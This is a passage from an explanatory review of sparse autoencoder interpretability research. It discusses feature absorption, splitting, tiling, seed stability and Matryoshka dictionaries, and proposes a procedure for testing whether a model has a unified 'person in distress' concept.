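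The measured rates probably understate the problem. The method misses words on which the main feature fires weakly and words for which two narrow features jointly represent the letter. It also stops working around layer 18, because by then the model has moved information about the letter from the word's position to the position where it will give the answer, so ablating features at the word has no effect. On the other hand, as Shi and colleagues observe, nobody has estimated how often the method finds absorption where there is none, and the tests on language models cover only spelling.

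### Why harm is harder to test

A similar experiment on harm would have a labeling problem that doesn't arise with first letters, because annotators and the model may disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose annotators mark 1,000 passages as describing harm, and a feature fires on 700 of them. Its recall against their labels is 70%. But if the model treats 150 of the other 300 passages as harmless, for instance because they describe hard but fair bargaining, an equally reasonable figure is the feature's recall for the model's own concept, which is 700 out of 850, or 82%.

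A probe for harm is also a weaker standard of comparison than a first-letter probe. The absorption rate counts only words that the probe classifies correctly, so it can't detect absorption where the probe fails. First-letter probes miss few words, but a harm probe trained mostly on violence might miss fraud, and the rate would then omit any absorption by a fraud feature. Harm can also be spread across a text. The letter S belongs to one word, but the harm in a story about a dishonest executor may become clear only over several sentences, and a feature may fire somewhere other than where the probe reads the activations.

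Chanin and colleagues describe a version of their method that would fit such concepts better. It replaces the ablation with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction a narrow feature supplies:

$$\frac{\hat{a}_l \cdot d_p}{a \cdot d_p} > \tau$$

Here *a* is the activation vector, $\hat{a}_l$ is the part of the reconstruction from feature *l*, $d_p$ is the probe's direction and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. In the distress example, this share is 1 for the grief feature on a passage about grief. The calculation works at every layer and doesn't require the model to give a one-word answer, but it no longer shows whether the model uses the direction.

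### Tiling a continuous range

Splitting can occur even when a concept has no narrower kinds. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clouds of random points in 100 dimensions. For every sparsity penalty up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two features. The larger dictionary did better because its features lay closer to more of the points, not because the clouds had any internal structure.

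The effect is easiest to calculate for a concept whose values form a circle of radius 1. Suppose a dictionary has *n* evenly spaced directions around the circle and uses only one of them at a time. A point is never more than an angle of π/*n* from the nearest direction. If the feature fires at the best strength for that point, the worst squared error is

$$\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

The error is 0.146 for 8 features, 0.038 for 16 and 0.010 for 32, so each doubling cuts it to about a quarter. More features therefore always lower the loss, although by less each time, and no number of features is the correct one.

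The incentive to split remains even when two features can fire at once. Four features, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly. But a point between two axes needs both features, and the average L1 penalty is 4/π, about 1.27. A very fine tiling of the circle lowers that average to nearly 1.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such concepts in real models. They called a multi-dimensional representation irreducible if no shift or rotation separates it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may be separable, because each can vary without the other, but a point on a circle is irreducible because its horizontal position limits its vertical one. The researchers expected an SAE to cover an irreducible plane with many features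 pointing in similar directions, so they grouped the SAE's features by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle.

A researcher who counted those features separately might have concluded that GPT-2 had no common representation of the days, but the common structure was in the group of features. Some groups are harder to find this way, because directions on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine of −1 even though they belong to the same concept.

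### How far tiling goes in practice

Tiling could also use up features that would otherwise represent something new. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of a fixed number of features among concepts. (A manifold here is a continuous shape, such as a circle or a sphere, on which a concept's values lie.) If concept *i* is present with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ features, the expected loss is

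$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the remaining loss on that concept. A concept that is simply present or absent needs one feature, and a second adds nothing. A continuous concept can keep benefiting from more. If it is common enough, its hundredth feature may lower the total loss more than the first feature for a rare concept would.

Which effect dominates depends on how quickly concepts become rarer down the frequency ranking and how quickly the loss on each concept falls as more features represent it. Suppose the *i*-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept represented by *n* features falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width of the dictionary. When β is smaller, it grows only as the width to the power $(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)$. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, for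 instance, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about 4.5 times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single continuous concept, a dictionary of 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

Those values of α and β are within the range of the researchers' rough estimates, but the estimate of β comes from artificial spheres on which every point had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling nearly stopped. The SAEs used about two features per dimension, one for each direction along an axis, and gained little from additional features. A plausible explanation is that the encoder activates a feature when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so a threshold that picks out a narrow arc at one strength picks out a wider arc at a higher strength.

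The researchers considered varying strength the more realistic case. They looked for signs of tiling in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and did not find large numbers of features pointing in nearly the same direction. One dictionary had a few dozen such near-duplicates, but the nearest neighbour of each one never fired. They left open whether tiling is a serious problem in practice.

Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on continuous concepts in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. As they allowed more features for each concept, reconstruction kept improving long after the features outnumbered the dimensions the concept occupied. Individual features responded to limited parts of a concept's range, much as some neurons respond to a preferred orientation or pitch. For the concept of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for particular decades and others for particular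 final digits.

Even when a concept's representations form a perfect circle, the concept may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the days of the week in three models and found that the representations were closer to seven separate states. When they moved the activations around the circle at an early layer, the model's later activity changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They also tested whether the positions between two days stand for times of day. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the plane of the circle changed it by between one and two hours. The representations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text, once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words.

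A dictionary with seven features might describe how the model represents weekdays well, but seven features would divide a truly continuous range at arbitrary points. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are already discrete, and that researchers don't fully understand why models are less sensitive to changes near familiar activations. They suggest colour as a better test of continuity. It would also be useful to test whether models represent how pleasant or intense a feeling is as a continuous range.

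### Why an optimal dictionary breaks up hierarchies

Absorption and splitting can look like unrelated accidents. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives both from a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. In the simplest case, take a broad feature and a narrow one whose directions are at an angle θ. Let *z* be the strength of the narrow feature and $\bar{z}$ its average over all inputs. The condition is that −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values of

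$$\frac{z - \bar{z}}{\bar{z}}$$

on inputs where the broad feature does not fire. Suppose the narrow feature fires at strength 1 on 5% of inputs, independently of the broad one. The expression then ranges from −1 to 19, which leaves room for every possible angle. Now suppose that the narrow feature fires only together with the broad one, as "labrador" should fire only together with "dog". On inputs without a dog, the narrow feature never fires and the expression is always −1. The condition requires cos θ = 1, so the two directions would have to be identical. A dictionary with separate, fully working features for "dog" and "labrador" is therefore never optimal under this loss.

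Splitting meets the condition by replacing "dog" with separate breeds, which don't occur together. Absorption meets it by turning "dog" into "dog of no listed breed", so it no longer overlaps with "labrador". Dorrell concludes that absorption is a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories covers whatever the others leave out. The same description fits the "distress" feature with 20% recall.

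Splitting also has no natural end in this theory. If two features fire on the same input, a new feature pointing straight at that input could rebuild it with less total activation strength. With unlimited width, one optimal dictionary has a separate feature for every data point. Several points can share a feature only if they lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant term, and points very close to that term need no feature. Dorrell's result suggests that an unlimited dictionary could end up as a list of training examples rather than the set of "true features" that Bricken and colleagues had conjectured it would reveal.

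Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on text like the SAE's training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly because one feature had begun to fire only when another did. A broad and a narrow feature can therefore coexist when researchers test an SAE on text unlike its training data. Dorrell acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, that the analysis assumes an ideal encoder, and that the tests covered only pairs and small groups of frequently active features.

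This result is relevant to the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, which assumed that an SAE splits a unified concept with probability 0.95. In an ideal, wide dictionary, any concept whose narrower kinds have their own directions would always split or absorb, unified or not, so seeing this happen would provide no evidence about whether the concept is unified. Real SAEs are less extreme, with absorption rates of at most about 0.35.

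The loss can also favour a broad feature over narrow ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers inputs on which *k* kinds of one family are present at the same time, such as several fruits. Suppose the penalty charges λ for each active feature, and let α now be the size of the part that sets each kind apart. Separate features cost $k\lambda$. A single shared feature costs λ plus an error of $\alpha^2$ for each kind. The shared feature is cheaper when

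$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two kinds and 0.28 for ten. If only one kind is present at a time, as in the distress example, no penalty is high enough to keep the broad feature. So a dictionary trained on text in which grief, fear and shame usually appear together could keep a broad distress feature, while one trained on more specialised passages would lose it, even if the model represented distress the same way in both kinds of text.

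These results all depend on treating single directions as the items of the dictionary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses small groups of directions as the items, and penalizes the use of groups rather than individual directions. It proves that if a multi-dimensional concept fits inside one group, every optimal solution keeps it in a single group. Changing the dictionary's items can therefore reverse the theoretical result even though the model stays the same.

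### Trained dictionaries may not reach the optimum

Theories of the best possible dictionary describe real SAEs only if training gets close to it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on a larger artificial dataset, to map where training recovers the true concepts and where it merges them. The dataset had 256 concepts in 64 dimensions. In versions without nested concepts, about eight were present at a time. In other versions, some concepts occurred only alongside a parent. For a single parent and child, theory predicts the absorbed solution from the distress example, with one feature for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child.

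In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the concepts and no feature was a clean merger of two. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used 12 to 28 times as many active features as concepts present. For a typical concept, the closest feature had a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true direction. In the best setting, fewer than 4% of the concepts had their own feature with a cosine of at least 0.95. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, and 3,300 further runs with a more usual training procedure also produced no full recoveries or mergers.

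Nesting had little effect, even when every concept belonged to a parent-child pair, but this is hard to interpret because nesting a concept also made it 32 times rarer. Plascencia tested only one set of concept directions and only the plain L1 design, without the techniques developers normally add to keep features from falling out of use. The setting was also much more crowded than that of Chanin and colleagues, who had four concepts in 50 dimensions. The results therefore don't cast doubt on the absorption seen in Gemma-2-2B, where ablation traced a letter to a particular narrow feature. They show another way for a concept to go missing from a dictionary. A researcher who trained one of these SAEs on unknown data would have seen excellent reconstruction but no clear feature for most concepts, although each of the 256 had its own direction.

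## Comparing dictionaries of different size, sparsity and random seed

When a dictionary has no feature that fires on every kind of distress, the cause may be its width, sparsity or random seed. A researcher can test this by training more dictionaries on the same language model and changing one setting at a time. Because the dictionaries share a model, differences between them come from the autoencoders.

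### A procedure for "person in distress"

The following steps combine methods that researchers have used on first letters, cities and other concepts with clear labels.

1. Write passages about several kinds of distress, such as grief, fear, shame and physical pain, with at least 100 of each. Some should name the feeling and others only imply it. Add near misses, such as a ship in distress, an encyclopedia entry on grief and someone crying with laughter.
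2. Put half the passages aside for testing, and keep different versions of one story in the same half.
3. Train a probe on the other half. Look for dictionary features whose encoder directions are close to the probe's, and for the single feature with the best F1 score.
4. Match these features with features in dictionaries of other widths, by the cosine between their decoder directions.
5. Count how many features the concept has split into at each width.
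6. Measure the recall of the broadest feature on each kind of distress separately.
7. Repeat the comparison at several sparsities and with several random seeds.

Without the near misses, a feature for sad vocabulary could pass as a feature for distress. The encyclopedia entry also separates the topic of grief from a person who is grieving. The test half is needed because a dictionary with 131,000 features has so many candidates that one may fit the first half of the passages by chance. Without the test half, wider dictionaries would look better simply because they have more candidates.

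The two searches in step 3 should usually agree. Chanin and colleagues got similar results from both when looking for first-letter features, where one feature, or at most a couple, stood out clearly. Measuring recall separately for each kind of feeling matters because an overall recall of 80% could mean that the feature misses a few cases of every kind, or that it fires on all the grief, fear and pain but never on shame.

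Researchers can count splits with the rule Chanin and colleagues used in their first-letter experiments. A feature added to a probe on the best *k* features counts as a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold because genuine splits, such as the one for the letter L, raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1, while the score for N barely changed.

A threshold chosen for splits into two features can miss much finer ones. Suppose distress has forty equally common kinds, each with its own feature that never fires by mistake. Any *k* of these features have a precision of 1 and a recall of *k*/40, so

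$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{40 + k}$$

The twelfth feature raises the F1 score by 0.0302 and the thirteenth by 0.0290. The count would stop at twelve, although those features cover only 30% of the cases. For a concept that may have split this finely, a plot of F1 against *k* is more informative than the count.

### Why researchers match features at a cosine of 0.7

Leask and colleagues wanted to distinguish new features from finer versions of old ones. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller dictionary already covers that information, the reconstruction includes it twice and gets worse.

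In the two smallest dictionaries, features whose cosine similarity to their closest counterpart was below about 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and features above that threshold tended to make it worse. For two SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was nearer 0.4, so 0.7 isn't a safe default for every model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, adopted 0.7 for comparisons between seeds. When they paired up the features of two dictionaries, the cosines formed two groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

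The choice of threshold matters for a concept like distress. In the arithmetic example of absorption, the grief feature was an equal mixture of the common distress direction and a direction of its own, so its cosine with the common direction is 0.707, barely above the threshold. Two such features, such as those for grief and fear, have a cosine of only 0.5 with each other. If the common part were slightly smaller, every narrow feature would count as new, and it would look as if four unrelated features had replaced the distress feature. A researcher should therefore repeat the matching at several thresholds and also compare each feature with the probe.

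### New features and combinations of old ones

Leask and colleagues call the two groups novel latents and reconstruction latents. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 22% higher than usual, compared with 13% for the larger one. Adding all the novel features to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, so small dictionaries miss some information altogether.

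The reconstruction latents mostly represent information the smaller dictionary already captured, but with fewer active features. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of related features in the smaller dictionary with their counterparts from the larger one, the number of active features almost always fell. Some groups were ordinary splits. In others, one feature of the larger dictionary was similar to several features of the smaller one and seemed to combine them.

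In their example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and uses only "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no feature for blue or for square.

Combinations like these could quickly multiply the features for people. A model that represents five kinds of distress and six kinds of people needs only eleven simple features. A dictionary that favours combinations could have thirty, including "frightened child" and "grieving soldier", and none for fear or children alone. Fear would then seem to be represented separately for each kind of person, even if the model used the same representation for everyone.

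Leask and colleagues built what they call a meta-SAE, the SAE that decomposed the Einstein feature, to test whether large dictionaries contain combinations of features. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a larger dictionary. It divided a rugby feature into parts including sports activities, words starting with R and references to Ireland. Its features closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

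The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The descriptions of its parts were still informative enough for a language model to pick the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But a meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder and tends to split and combine features in the same way, so its parts may not be the basic units of the model being studied either.

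Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the width to suit the task. They also tested how well the single best feature could classify text in eight datasets, including one on the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The relationship between width and accuracy was complicated and differed between datasets. A claim that a model has "forty features for suffering" therefore means little without the dictionary's width and sparsity.

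### How many features return with another seed

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, using the same data in the same order. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that maximized the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

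Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features, trained on the small open model Pythia-160M with different random seeds, had 42% of their features in common. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, the overlap was 30%. Adding more seeds matched more features, but slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

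A feature that appears with only one seed may still have a clear meaning. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted its firings well. The nearest feature from the other seed fired on fragments inside longer words. So even if a researcher finds a clear feature for, say, a debtor's shame, a dictionary trained with another seed may not have it.

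Training settings also affect how much dictionaries from different seeds overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those with more active features, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These effects may explain why Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty and mostly smaller dictionaries, found counterparts for 94% of features when they compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size.

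Researchers who rely on public dictionaries may not be able to check how much a result depends on the random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, the collection in which Chanin and colleagues measured most of their absorption rates.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that don't reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 that contained a matching feature, meaning one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 0.75. Many features had a match in nearly every other SAE, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

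Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also rarer and more about the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable features, which more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings. This is mildly encouraging for a search for distress, since a broad distress feature would probably be common and about meaning.

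The unstable features had different individual directions in each run, but together they covered much the same subspace. If features for distress behave this way, two seeds may divide the same region of the activation space differently, so the number and meaning of the narrow features would change from run to run. A researcher should therefore compare the subspace that all the distress features span, as well as the individual features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly notes that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent than single features, and recommends reporting stability across seeds together with the reconstruction error.

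### Broad features that disappear and return

The results on seeds and combinations suggest that larger dictionaries are less stable and more fragmented, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that broad features should come back with enough width and enough active features. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, only a few of which are present in any one text. Their recovery principle holds that larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. A feature that matches a common atom should therefore stay as the dictionary grows, while the additional width goes to rarer atoms.

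To state this formally, number the *M* atoms from the most common to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom *i* is present in a text. A dictionary with *m* features recovers atom *i* if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of all atoms outside the *m* most frequent, and the constant *C* doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, so rarer atoms meet the condition. For example, if the frequency of the *i*-th most frequent atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$. The number of atoms certain to be recovered then grows as the square root of *m*, so a dictionary 100 times as wide guarantees recovery of only 10 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

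The proof assumes that the dictionary's reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible, that its number of active features matches the number of atoms in a text, and that the strengths of the atoms vary freely. The last assumption rules out the shortcut in the blue-square example, because a "blue square" feature always adds blue and square in the same ratio and so can't exactly reconstruct an input that is strongly blue but only faintly square.

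Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly for finding texts with similar meanings. The researchers trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 features, on vectors for about 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 73% of the features for Google's model and 69% for Nvidia's had a match in every larger dictionary, using a cosine threshold of 0.7. Matching features by when they fired instead gave 60% and 66%.

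Dictionaries overlapped less when they were trained on different collections of text. Those with 16,384 features shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For comparison, principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gave at most 15% overlap and usually close to none. The similarity of the texts alone therefore doesn't explain the overlap between SAEs.

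These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they first seem to, because both studies are consistent with a stable core of common features and many rarer ones that depend on the run. When Peng and colleagues changed the seed for Google's model, 87% of features had a match at a width of 4,096, but only 55% did at 32,768. Features that fired often were also more likely to persist as width increased, though this relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

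The test most relevant to distress used hierarchies of categories. Peng and colleagues measured how well single features identified the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. At every level of these hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest in one of the two widest dictionaries, which had 65,536 and 131,072 features.

Some broad features disappeared from one dictionary to the next. The table shows the recall of the feature closest to "starts with A" in three dictionaries for Google's model, on words with four different beginnings.

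| Width | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the feature for A. Each still contained a substantial part of the A direction. A researcher who compared only the first two dictionaries would have concluded that the feature for A was splitting permanently.

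Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that represents pets, cats and dogs. If a dictionary has room for only one feature, the best choice is a mixture that fires on both cats and dogs. With two, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no feature fires on all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent pet, cat and dog separately.

The example also shows why a broad feature in a very small dictionary is weak evidence of a unified concept. The dictionary may have combined several things because it lacked room to separate them. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate features in the largest dictionary. A feature for "suffering" in a small dictionary could be a similar mixture, so it is better evidence of a unified concept if it persists or reappears in a large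 one.

### The number of active features

The A feature was no longer lost at middle widths when the researchers allowed 128 active features at every dictionary width. In the main experiment, the limit was 32 for widths up to 4,096, then 64, and 128 for the two largest. The researchers suggest that splitting may mostly come from allowing too few active features. Because the limit rose with width in the main experiment, the higher limit may also partly explain why the A feature returned at the largest widths.

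When the limit on active features rose from 32 to 128, the share of features in the 4,096-feature dictionary that persisted in all larger ones fell from 73% to 59% for Google's model and from 69% to 64% for Nvidia's. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries trained with different seeds agreed less when more features were active. The setting that best preserves a broad feature may therefore make the rest of the dictionary less reproducible, which is a good reason to vary sparsity separately from width.

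The shared part of a concept can also move between features as the dictionary's settings change. Peng and colleagues compared the directions of 22 features for words starting with A, most of them for particular two-letter beginnings. The median cosine between them was 0.144 in a dictionary with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072. In their explanation, narrow features contain the shared direction when the dictionary has too few features or too low a limit on active features, and lose it when a broad feature represents it separately. Features for grief, fear and shame could therefore have very low cosines with each other even if the dictionary has a distress feature that works well.

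If these results carry over to concepts like distress, they change how much we can learn from a split. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wide dictionary with plenty of active features has a 0.3 probability of splitting a unified concept, instead of the earlier 0.95, and a 0.9 probability of splitting a scattered one. Starting from even odds, a split would then raise the chance that the concept is scattered to 75%, compared with 51% under the earlier numbers. If the broad feature remained intact, the chance would fall to about 13%.

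### Two assumptions about absorption

Chanin and colleagues had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion, that changing the width or sparsity probably wouldn't be enough to remove absorption. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes about the strengths of broad and narrow concepts. Let a broad concept have strength $z_p$ and direction $a_p$, and let a narrow one have strength $z_c$ and direction $a_c$. For any amount of absorption δ,

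$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p - \delta z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c + \delta a_p)$$

This is the exchange from Chanin and colleagues' proof, written for concepts of any strength. An SAE feature can't fire with negative strength, so the exchange works only if $z_p - \delta z_c \geq 0$ on every input.

The proof gives both concepts a strength of 1, so this condition holds even at full absorption. Peng and colleagues allow the narrow concept to be stronger than the broad one. Suppose "pet" has strength 0.2 and "dog" has strength 0.9 in some text. Absorbing half of the pet direction would require the pet feature to fire at 0.2 − 0.45, or −0.25. Their assumptions guarantee that some inputs would require a negative activation however small δ is, so any absorption makes some reconstructions inexact.

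These dictionaries also limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their total strength. If the limit leaves room for both the broad feature and the narrow one, turning off the broad one does not reduce the training loss. If the limit is too low, or if training uses an L1 penalty, absorption can still reduce the overall loss even if it causes some error. This is consistent with the A feature disappearing at low limits.

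For distress, the answer to this disagreement depends on how strong the general distress component is relative to the grief component in a particular model. If the general component is always at least as strong, an SAE can absorb it without error. If their relative strengths vary widely, absorption makes some reconstructions worse. A researcher could estimate both strengths with probes on the same passages, although probes for such closely related concepts may be hard to separate.

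The experiments do not establish whether the recovery principle holds for concepts of people. They used an embedding model, which produces a single vector for each text, whereas a model that generates text has activations for each token. Peng and colleagues propose testing those activations next. Their labelled hierarchies also cover only spelling, places and species, where the correct category is rarely in dispute. Even there, the result could depend on the wording of the input, since no dictionary reliably identified a city's continent until the researchers put the city's name into a question about its continent.

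In the largest dictionary for Google's model, they also found 114,762 pairs in which a broad feature usually fired whenever a narrower one did. Some of these pairs formed a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Broad and narrow features on ordinary subjects can therefore coexist in one dictionary. However, the search accepted pairs in which the broad feature failed to fire in up to about 30% of the cases where the narrow one did, so some broad features may still have gaps.

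### When the number of features levels off

If every increase in width produces more features for distress, a researcher might hope that the number eventually settles at the true one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested for this kind of levelling off in a small network. They didn't count features directly, because rare features would then count as much as common ones. Instead, they computed each feature's share $q_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, and defined the effective number of features as

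$$F = e^{-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i}$$

If ten features have equal shares, *F* is 10. If one of them has nearly all the activation, *F* is close to 1.

The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three simple tasks, each of which was to report whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers trained dictionaries with between 32 and 1,024 features. With a sparsity coefficient of 0.1 or more, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept growing at every width they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

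This result need not contradict that of Peng and colleagues, even though one study attributes splitting to too weak a penalty and the other to too tight a limit, because the two studies measure different things. Bereska and colleagues measure how many features share the activation, while Peng and colleagues test whether a broad feature still fires on all its cases. The number of features can level off while the broad feature still misses some of its cases.

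The earlier example with four kinds of distress shows the difference. In the faithful code, the distress feature has 56% of the total activation and each narrow feature has 11%, so *F* is about 3.7. In the absorbed code, the activation is spread more evenly, so *F* rises to about 5.0. Both codes have the same model and width. If every dictionary in a sweep absorbed the concept in the same way, *F* would be about 5.0 for all of them, and the distress feature would still miss 80% of its cases.

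Bereska and colleagues also note that absolute counts depend on the SAE's design, and recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings. They tested different SAE widths on a small network with a known task, and did not repeat this test on a language model.

### Reading a sweep for emotions, harm or people

None of these experiments ran the whole procedure on emotions, harm or kinds of people. The closest is the test on Amazon reviews by Leask and colleagues, but a product complaint is a poor stand-in for a person in distress. The results on other concepts still suggest how to interpret the patterns that the procedure might produce on these topics.

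| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The broad feature has low recall at middle widths, but recovers when more features can be active | The dictionary allowed too few active features |
| The narrow features change with the seed, but span the same subspace | Different runs divided the same region differently |
| The broad feature exists only in the smallest dictionaries | The small dictionary may have merged separate things, or the larger ones may have split a unified concept |
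| No dictionary has a broad feature, but a probe trained on some kinds of distress works on the others | The dictionaries missed a common direction |
| No dictionary has a broad feature, and the probe fails on new kinds of distress | The model's concept may be scattered |

The last two patterns look identical in the dictionaries, and only the probe tells them apart.

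## Repeating the analysis with other methods

Changing an SAE's width, sparsity or seed can't remove a bias that all ordinary SAEs share, because they all learn only from reconstruction and sparsity. A researcher can avoid that bias by analysing the same activations with a different method. If one method splits distress into forty pieces and another leaves it whole, the split is at least partly due to the first method, since the model was the same both times.

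A method built to find broad features will tend to find them even if the model has no common part that matches them. A single distress feature from such a method is therefore weaker evidence that the model has a unified concept of distress than one from an ordinary SAE, which tends to split broad features. Agreement between two methods is most informative when they have opposite biases.

### Dictionaries that keep broad features

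An ordinary SAE absorbs because one active feature costs less than two. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, counter this with additional reconstruction terms. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the features have a fixed order, and training requires several nested sets of them (the first $m_1$, the first $m_2$ and so on) each to rebuild the input without the rest:

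$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and the last term revives features that have stopped firing. The earliest features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to become broad and common.

The earlier example, with one distress feature and four narrower ones, shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest set contains only the distress feature.

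| | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the distress feature alone | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average error of the whole dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ | 0.45 | 0.33 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the last two rows, so it is lower for the absorbed code. Adding the first row makes the loss lower for the faithful code unless λ is above about 1.7.

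The same term can also produce a broad feature for a scattered concept. Suppose the model represents grief, fear, loneliness and shame with four perpendicular directions and no common part. A first feature that fires only on grief leaves an average error of 0.15. One that points along the average of the four directions fires at half strength on all four kinds of distress and leaves the same error. Reconstruction by the first feature therefore doesn't favour the narrow one, and a slight overlap from shared vocabulary would favour the broad one. Testing a broad feature on a kind of distress missing from the training text would show whether it is only an average or represents a real common part. An averaged feature wouldn't fire on a new kind with its own perpendicular direction, whereas a feature for a common part would fire on a new kind that shared that part.

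Martin-Linares and Ling report that Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs' reconstructions were competitive, and their scores on several tests held steady or improved as the dictionary grew. However, they require extra computation for the additional reconstructions, and their features still vary between training runs and can be redundant.

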